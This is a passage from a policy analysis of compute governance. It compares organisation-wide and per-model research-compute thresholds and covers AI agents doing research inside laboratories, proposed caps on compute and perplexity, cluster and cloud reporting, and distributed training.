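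Another option is to keep the $1 billion threshold but apply it to total spending over several years. Z.ai's research spending in the first half of 2026 was a third higher than a year earlier. If that spending doesn't fall, the company's total since January 2025 will pass $1 billion by the end of 2026, so a 36-month threshold would cover it, assuming all its research qualifies. On the same assumptions, MiniMax would follow by mid-2027. Z.ai could soon exceed $1 billion in a single year, since it raised about 31.4 billion Hong Kong dollars (roughly $4 billion) in July, partly for training and computing infrastructure.

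A $1 billion threshold would therefore miss some followers for only a few years, but those years can matter. DeepSeek released V3 only 19 months after High-Flyer spun it off.

### Why followers may need less research compute

A follower can skip some of the leaders' failed experiments, and Denain and Wu list several ways that what the leaders have learned can spread. Researchers publish papers and exchange rumours, and competitors study how a model behaves to work out how its developer built it. Developers can also train on a leading model's outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to put their effort.

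Distillation has the best documentation at MiniMax. Anthropic disclosed that the company had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. A rule that made MiniMax count the compute behind those answers would hardly change its total. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and came from a model with 100 billion active parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token, all 13 million would take

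1.3 × 10^7 × 2,000 × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 5 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about one part in 600 of DeepSeek-V3's final run. The answers are valuable because of the research and training that went into Claude, and no count of MiniMax's own compute includes those.

The evidence that followers save on research is mixed, since MiniMax's share for final runs fits the idea and Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could be a sign of distillation. They give this little weight, because the model might have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

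Patel and colleagues think that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek's engineers also spent months developing multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93%.

Ordinary progress in algorithms may explain most of V3's low compute. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, or by a factor of 2.2 over the seven months between GPT-4o and V3. Based on Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, a model of equal ability should have needed between 4.5 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^25 by December 2024. V3 took slightly less than the bottom of that range. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the fall is tenfold a year, which would lower the range enough to include V3. DeepSeek may therefore not have needed much help from distillation to keep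 V3's training compute so low, although the general progress it drew on came partly from other companies' research.

Interconnects, a newsletter on language models, similarly describes Kimi K3 as the result of scaling up known areas such as data, algorithms and architecture. It says Moonshot did this with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI.

American companies now learn from Chinese models too. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, and that the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Moonshot has since put K3.1 Pro's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Any company with enough chips to run the model can build on it without paying for pre-training. An organisation-wide count would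 include only the compute that company added, which might be very little.

### Designating developers by what their models can do

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread beyond the biggest spenders, but argue that frontier companies would still need their own rules. This argument is partly persuasive. The leaders usually reach new abilities first, so their safety reports can give everyone else early warning of what smaller developers may be able to build a year later. A company with a large research programme also has more methods worth stealing and more unreleased models that could be misused.

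However, the reply doesn't address the risk from the follower's own model. If DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes the weights of a model that can help someone make a weapon, nobody can recall the copies, and the harm to victims is the same even if another company had that capability first. A law based on research spending therefore needs some way to cover developers that spend little.

Under Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can consider a model's test results, size, data and number of users, as well as its training compute, when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk even though it is below every numerical threshold. A law on organisations could work the same way, covering companies above a spending threshold by default and letting the regulator designate others based on what their models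 can do.

Such a rule could start from public test scores. In October 2026, a rule designating every developer whose best model scored within five points of the leader on Artificial Analysis's index would have covered Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google. A three-point margin would have covered only Anthropic and Moonshot. A general index is also a rough guide to danger, so the regulator should use it only to choose which models to test for specific abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Chayes and colleagues find thresholds based on such tests promising, but think it is unsettled which tests are trustworthy enough.

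Capability tests suit open-weight models from abroad particularly well. A regulator can download K3.1 Pro and test it without Moonshot's cooperation, whereas it would struggle to check a Chinese company's total research compute. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so there may be no cloud provider with records of its compute use.

Timing is the main drawback. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23 and released the weights less than two weeks later, which would have left a regulator very little time to test the model and impose duties. Designation would work better if it applied to the company and also covered its later models, so that after one strong release, the next model would fall under the law before its training began.

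Arnold and Bernardo recommend using a compute threshold as the first filter, then testing the capabilities of models that exceed it. DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen below the threshold, so its capabilities would not have been tested. If the law is to cover developers like DeepSeek, the regulator must be able to test a model below the threshold, at least when its public scores are close to the leaders'.

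## AI agents that do research inside the laboratories

Counting an organisation's research compute requires separating it from the compute used to serve customers. This was easier when laboratories used inference mostly for customers and did research mostly by training models. They now also use AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write code, start experiments and interpret the results. This work is inference, often done with the same model and on the same chips that serve customers. It belongs in research compute because it helps to develop AI, but a log of chip-hours alone doesn't show which inference was for research and which was for customers.

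### How much research the agents do

Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code.

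Agents also run experiments. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, they studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, $18,000 buys about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, so a laboratory would need about 12,500 projects of this size to add 10^26 FLOP to its total.

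According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the work fully autonomously. To produce these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how much of it AI was doing, so the figures depend on Claude's assessment of its own role. They also measure tasks rather than compute. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

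METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. It estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders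 can't fully check these conclusions.

Anthropic has its own early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed that threshold.

Any fixed threshold in FLOP goes out of date sooner if models improve faster than compute grows. But agents use compute to do research that salaried staff used to do, so a count of compute captures more of the total research effort.

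### Reporting how a laboratory divides its compute

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. One is the distribution of compute, for which a company would report how many FLOP it used for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for internal inference and for service to customers. The sum of everything except service to customers would be close to the organisation's total research compute, although internal inference also includes office work unrelated to research.

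A shift towards internal inference would suggest that agents were doing more of the research. Comparing internal inference with external inference, which serves customers, helps to rule out ordinary growth. If both double, the company may just have grown, but if internal inference rises from a tenth of external inference to half, the company has probably changed how it works. Chan and colleagues warn that these shares can also change for other reasons. A more efficient model does the same work with less compute, and a surge in customer demand could lower the internal share while automation continued.

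A second proposed measure is the cost of compute as a percentage of all research and development spending. For OpenAI in 2024 it may have been about 64%. The percentage could rise because AI was replacing human labour, because chips had become more expensive, or because training runs had grown larger. Knowing how the compute was distributed would help to identify the cause.

Chan and colleagues think companies could report how their compute is distributed because they probably already track it meticulously to control costs and plan infrastructure. A pre-training run, for instance, requires months of planning and reserved hardware. Companies would still need a system for labelling the work, perhaps with one classifier for jobs on the computing cluster and another for agent and chat logs. Anthropic's stock-market filing, which separates research from service to customers, supports Chan and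 colleagues' view, as does its one-week estimate for July.

Companies may still be unwilling to publish the figures, because competitors could learn how much compute they have and how productively they use it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry. An industry total would be enough to follow the trend, but a regulator applying a threshold would need each company's figures. It would also need a way to check them, since a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

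### Four doubtful cases

Solo, the invented laboratory, has a final run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a yearly research total of 10^27 FLOP. Suppose it also runs a chat service that uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and then starts to use compute in four new ways.

| New use of compute | FLOP in a year | Added to one model's count | Added to Solo's research total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers use a coding agent | 10^26 | Usually 0 | 10^26 |
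| The sales department uses the same agent | 2 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 |
| Solo trains its next model on a tenth of its customers' conversations | 3 × 10^25 | 0 or 3 × 10^25 | 0 or 3 × 10^25 |
| The released model keeps learning from a tenth of the text it handles | 6 × 10^25 | 0 or 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |

When researchers use a coding agent, an organisation-wide count should include the agent's inference and any experiments it starts. A per-model count mostly leaves this compute out, unless the agent generates training data. The European Commission excludes failed experiments because they improve a model only through the lessons that people learn from them. That reason would no longer apply if an agent read the results of a failed run and wrote the next training program itself, but the rule would still exclude the compute. Assigning the agent's work to a particular model would also be difficult,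 because an agent that repairs shared software may help every model the company makes.

When the sales department uses the same agent to draft a sales pitch, it isn't doing AI research, so neither count should include that use. A law that defined research compute as everything except service to customers would include it. That would add 2 × 10^25 FLOP to Solo's total, which hardly matters, but it could also make a bank or a supermarket chain look like an AI laboratory because its staff use agents all day. Defining research compute by its purpose avoids this error.

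The company then has to record the purpose of its internal inference. Dean and Larsen propose that it log which account used each piece of inference and any research jobs the agent launched. A sales account that started training runs would stand out. A researcher who used the sales account only to get advice on an experiment would be harder to detect, and an auditor might have to read the transcript.

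If a company classifies work by its purpose at the time, conversations with customers count as serving customers, including those it later trains on. Dean and Larsen would count the compute behind any conversation that the company trains on, even if it paraphrases the text first. In their example, these conversations use 2% of a company's compute. Their rule would stop a laboratory from treating its chat service as an uncounted source of training data, but it would require revising earlier totals.

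The choice could greatly affect a per-model count. If Solo's next model also has a final run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, adding the conversations brings it to 1.1 × 10^26, just above a threshold of 10^26. They would add only 3% to the yearly research total of 10^27. Neither figure is a good measure of the data's value, since the most useful part of a conversation may be the customer's correction, which took no compute to write.

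**A model that keeps learning after release.** Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that all of such a model's inference might count as training. The arithmetic suggests a way to separate the two, because adjusting the parameters takes about twice as many operations as producing or reading a token. If the model learns from a tenth of the text it handles, and can reuse the calculations it made while answering, the learning takes

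3 × 10^26 × 0.1 × 2 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year.

Solo's released model began at 8 × 10^25, so it would pass 10^26 after four months of learning from a tenth of the text. That would fall to 12 days if it learned from all the text, or to 20 days if it still learned from a tenth but the regulator counted every answer as training too. In each case, customers would already be using the model when it crossed the threshold, too late for any test that the law required before release. The EU's rule may not count this learning, because Recital 111 refers to improvements made before deployment.

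If a model keeps learning while in use, an organisation-wide count would add the compute for that learning to each year's total, and nobody would have to decide when the updates had produced a new model. But a firm could then accumulate a large research total just by running a popular service on a downloaded model that keeps learning. A rule that covered only firms with at least one large training run of their own would exclude this firm, unless the law counted the continued learning as such a run.

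Uncertainty about the sales agent and the conversations changes Solo's research total by only about 4%, from 1.16 × 10^27 to 1.21 × 10^27. In the per-model counts, however, the doubtful items determine whether two of its models cross the threshold. The organisation-wide count is steadier because the final run is a small part of Solo's research. It would lose this advantage at a company that used many times more compute to serve customers than to do research, because a small change in how the company classified that service could greatly change its research total.

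### Capping research compute

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown. A few days later the company published its measures of AI development, including how it allocates compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could become a critical means of slowing it. Anthropic's measures are for disclosure and don't set a limit.

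Dean and Larsen propose that a company publish its allocation of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor verify it. The company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had classified as having minimal effect on capabilities. In their example of a slowdown, the share of the company's compute used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while the share used to serve customers grows to 51%.

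Limiting research to a fixed percentage of a company's compute wouldn't restrain it for long. If the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, 20% of the new total would exceed 66% of the original total in about ten months. A lasting limit would have to be an absolute amount. Laboratories would still find ways to do more with the same compute, but probably more slowly, because they could run fewer experiments.

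Doubtful cases also matter much more under a cap than under a threshold that only triggers duties. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, Solo gains nothing by relabelling its researchers' coding agent as office work, because its total is still far above the threshold. If the law instead caps research at 10^27 FLOP, the same relabelling lets Solo do another 10^26 FLOP of research. Dean and Larsen consider misclassified work and research on outside compute two of the most worrying ways around their system, partly because a company could use them without lying outright.

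### Capping perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before any later training. The model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next, and its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. With natural logarithms,

perplexity = e^loss.

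A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits on loss and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on November 30. They argued that cautious laboratories would fall behind without shared rules, and pointed to OpenAI's own costly pause in training and testing that September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the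 first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the limit.

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he objects that a limit on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Models with similar loss can also differ in capability. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Laboratories also measure loss on their own private code, so their figures aren't comparable. Even on the same text, a model that splits it into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, which raises its loss per token.

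OpenAI's record supports Kaplan's main objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight models, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If leading laboratories' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

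A cap on research compute would cover reinforcement learning, and one set at OpenAI's 2024 level would have forced the company to cut back in 2025, when its research spending rose sharply. But it would miss gains in efficiency. METR's finding that compute growth doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration also suggests that compute is an incomplete measure. Mowshowitz quotes a comment that perplexity is a much better guide than compute alone because compute misses these gains. Perplexity reflects better pre-training methods even when they need no extra compute.

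A better post-training method that needed no extra compute would go undetected under either cap. Detecting it requires testing what the finished models can do. Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, and Anthropic plans to give several such groups access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. With that access, evaluators could also read the agents' logs and check whether an agent listed under office work had been running experiments.

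## Reporting of compute clusters and cloud use as a way to check an organisation's total

Evaluators can read a laboratory's logs only if the company lets them in. To check a company's total from outside, a regulator also needs records from other parties, such as the firms that sell or rent it chips. The US government began to require such records in 2023 and dropped the attempt in 2025.

### The American rule on large clusters

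Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for single models and also directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines such a cluster as machines in one data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

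At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 101,000 chips. At 30% utilisation they would perform 3 × 10^19 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 would take

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^19) ≈ 3.3 million seconds,

or about 39 days. In a year the cluster would perform 9.5 × 10^26 operations, nearly as many as the invented laboratory Solo uses for all its research.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have had to notify the bureau if they planned, within six months, any cluster above 10^20 operations a second or any training run above 10^26 operations. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The proposal dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in one data centre, so machines in separate buildings might have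 counted as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

The rule never took effect. After President Trump revoked the 2023 order, a January 2025 order directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions taken under the 2023 order that conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). The policy database AGORA lists the rule as a proposal that the government had not finalised.

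Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have given a regulator any company's research total. It applied to each cluster separately, so a company with ten unconnected clusters of 90,000 H100s would have had none to report, although together they could perform 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP a year at 30% utilisation. The rule also covered a cluster's capacity rather than its use, and an owner may use a cluster for research, serve customers with it, lease it out or leave it half idle. Cloud companies would probably have filed most of the reports on the clusters that OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

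Capacity is more useful for ruling companies out. An H100 running at full speed all year performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so a company that uses fewer than 32,000 of them can't reach 10^27 FLOP in a year. Sundry, a hypothetical firm with 20,000 H100s, would be exempt from a threshold at that level without anyone examining its 400 projects. If the law gave 8-bit operations equal weight, however, the limit would fall to 16,000 chips, and Sundry would have to show how it used its chips.

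### What different records would show about Solo

Suppose Solo does its 10^27 FLOP of research on 107,000 H100s at 30% utilisation and runs its chat service on another 32,000. It owns 40,000 chips but leases 10,000 of them to a start-up. It rents 60,000 from an American cloud provider and 49,000 from a provider abroad. If each group is a separate cluster, all of them are too small to fall under the American rule.

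| Record | H100s attributed to Solo | Why the figure may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | 40,000 | Omits rented chips and includes the start-up's |
| The American provider's bills | 60,000 | Omits Solo's own chips and the foreign provider's |
| Both providers' bills | 109,000 | Omits Solo's own chips and includes some of the chat service |
| Both providers' bills, plus the chips Solo owns and uses | 139,000 | Includes the whole chat service |
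| Solo's job-scheduling logs | 107,000 | Depends on Solo's own labels |

The two providers' bills come within 2% of the correct figure, but only because two errors nearly cancel out. The job-scheduling logs, which come from the software that assigns jobs to chips, show which account used how many chips and for how long. They are the only record in the table that separates research from customer service. But Solo controls the scheduling software and could also run jobs outside it.

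Solo's audited accounts would give a total in dollars. They cover chips in every country and usually separate research from the cost of serving customers. But the regulator has to know prices and utilisation to convert dollars into FLOP, and uncertainty about utilisation alone can change the result by a factor of two, as it did for OpenAI.

A regulator could also check a declared total against electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate a 10-megawatt site with about 10,000 H100s, so Solo's 139,000 should draw roughly 139 megawatts. If Solo declared 50,000 chips but its data centres drew 139 megawatts, the regulator would have good reason to investigate. Erben and colleagues, who survey ways to verify training compute under the EU's per-model rule, consider such comparisons highly feasible but warn that they would not detect fraudulent reporting.

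Chip sales are more useful for finding who owns chips than for finding the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips in specific facilities, although it was looking only for large sites. TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips, so a regulator could in principle follow new ones from the factory to their first owner. The regulator would then need lease records to find out who was using them.

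Cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill for them. Erben and colleagues point out that these records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. The limit is closer to an organisation's total research compute, because most of that other work is research too.

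An organisation's total is also easier to check than a per-model count when work is split among providers. If Solo trained one model on both providers' chips, neither provider would see the whole run. A regulator checking a per-model count would have to find out which chips had been used for that model, while one checking the total would only have to add up the compute that each provider billed.

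But the regulator has to receive all the bills. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help or would have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest instead encouraging developers to request usage data from their cloud providers and submit it voluntarily as proof. That would rely on developers' honesty, since they could leave out a provider. And if a developer owns the cloud business, as Google does, its bills aren't independent evidence.

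### Identity checks on cloud customers

To add up a company's cloud use, a regulator has to know which customers belong to that company. Banks already collect this kind of information to prevent money laundering. Erben and colleagues describe a similar scheme in which cloud providers could record each large customer's corporate structure, ultimate owners and reason for using the chips.

The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreigners who bought American cloud services through foreign resellers, covering names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. American providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the size threshold. These reports would have omitted every American laboratory, as well as any foreign company that used 10^27 operations in a year on runs of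 9 × 10^25 each.

For an organisation-wide count, it would make more sense to require providers to report any customer that uses a lot of chips, whatever the purpose. If providers reported every customer with more than 5,000 H100s, a company would have to spread research on Solo's scale over at least 22 providers to avoid appearing in any report.

A US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 already takes customers' parent companies into account. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip export restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre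 that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The measure also avoids the problem of 8-bit arithmetic, because an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones and so gets the same score for both.

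The export rule adds up capacity across data centres that are networked to share work and data as a single whole. An organisation-wide count would also have to include unconnected sites. The rule doesn't measure how customers use the chips, but it does give sellers and data-centre operators a reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which they would also need to know for an organisation-wide count.

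### Compute accounting for international agreements

Verifying an agreement between governments to ban large training runs would be harder than totalling a company's research compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify enough entries to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. They might check an entry by repeating part of the job in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also try to identify jobs from the chips' power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult against a government determined to cheat.

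Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors assume a cheat could achieve 50% utilisation. On H100s, a run of that size would take about 56 million chip-hours. A data centre with 101,000 H100s has 218 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, so inspectors would have to verify that at least 162 million of them, or 74%, went to permitted uses. If a government had ten such data centres and could combine their unverified time, inspectors would have to verify more than 97% of the total.

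A regulator that needs only a research total can start with all of a company's chip time and count it as research unless the company proves otherwise. Solo's research and chat service together use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. To stay below a threshold of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, Solo would have to prove that 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 15% of the total, went to serving customers. An auditor could check this against paying customers' own records of what they bought, though free users seldom have such records.

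Small errors also matter less when checking a total than when looking for a single forbidden run. If a company mislabels 3% of its chip time, its research total changes by a few per cent, which affects whether the rules cover the company only if its total is near the threshold. In the example with ten data centres, 3% of the chip time is 65 million chip-hours, enough to hide a forbidden run.

The comparison is partly unfair, because a research total identifies companies for closer supervision, whereas compute accounting is meant to rule out a particular run. Scher and Thiergart also assume that the cheaters would be well-resourced governments. They expect most of the verification methods they survey to need years of development, although physical inspections can often substitute for them. A national regulator dealing with companies can demand documents and fine those that lie. Under a cap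 on research compute, however, its job would be closer to a treaty inspector's.

### Training spread over many small sites

A duty to report large clusters works best if large training runs need large clusters. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training runs spread over many small sites with ordinary internet connections. The simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed every compute threshold in force while keeping every site too small for any reporting rule proposed so far to cover.

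Training across multiple sites would be expensive. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would cost about $31 million, about three times the cost of training in one place. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the estimate is $3.8 billion. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest published run of this kind used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Rahman is confident that such training is feasible but much less sure of the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

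Adding up compute by owner would help, because the total includes every site, however small. Spreading a training run across sites also makes the total larger. In Rahman's simulation of the run at the EU's threshold, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to achieve 10^25 operations of useful compute after losses from poor coordination between sites. The finished model is only as good as one that a normal data centre could train with 6.4 × 10^24 operations, partly because small sites can't hold a model of the ideal size. The developer would therefore add about four times as much compute to its total as if it had trained an equally good model in one place.

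Reporting helps only if the regulator knows who owns the sites. A developer willing to hide a training run could also hide its purchases by making them through other companies. Rahman recommends a register of chips, audits of suspicious hardware purchases, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Spreading a run over many sites takes more chips and staff, so each of these measures is more likely to work. A register would still miss many older chips, and developers can combine old and new chips in one run.

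Koopmanschap and Barten also think that regulators can track new chips more easily than they can find hidden sites. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A site of that size holds about 10,000 H100s, which at 30% utilisation perform just under 10^26 FLOP in a year. A company could therefore exceed a yearly threshold of 10^26 with two or three sites that satellites might not detect, but its chip purchases would be harder to hide.

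Counting by owner can fail altogether if many owners train one model together. The largest published run that Rahman cites trained a model called Covenant-72B on the combined computers of participants who didn't have to trust one another. In a larger project of this kind, each participant's yearly total might be tiny even if the finished model was powerful. A per-model count would add up all their contributions, so it would work better here than an organisation-wide count.

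### Confidentiality and the cost of reporting

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its 2024 rule to apply to at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had reported. At an assumed $200 an hour, each company would have spent about $67,000 a year, very little for a business that could afford 100,000 advanced chips.

Confidentiality was a bigger concern. Companies would have had to report the size and location of their clusters, how they protected their models from theft, and how the models performed in tests for dangerous abilities. The bureau called this information "extremely sensitive" and planned to protect it under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the President decides that withholding the information would harm national defence.

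To check a company's yearly research total, the regulator needs only chip-hours, utilisation and evidence of how much compute went to customers, not model designs or test results. Unless it wanted to inspect data centres, it could also do without their addresses, and so avoid creating a list that could help a thief or saboteur. Competitors could still learn a good deal from a company's total, and some cloud providers compete with the laboratories that rent their chips. Providers should therefore send their reports directly to the regulator, which should keep the figures for individual companies secret.

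Auditing the totals would cost more than collecting notices, because someone has to check how companies divide their compute between research and serving customers. But the regulator would need to audit only companies that have enough chips to reach the regulatory threshold and report a total below it. If the duties start at 10^27 FLOP a year, a company that reports twice that amount needs no audit, since it has nothing to gain by exaggerating. A company with fewer than 32,000 H100s needs none either, because it can't reach the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic.

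Capacity figures would rule out far fewer companies under a per-model threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator would have to check many more. About 3,200 H100s at full speed could complete a run of that size in a year.
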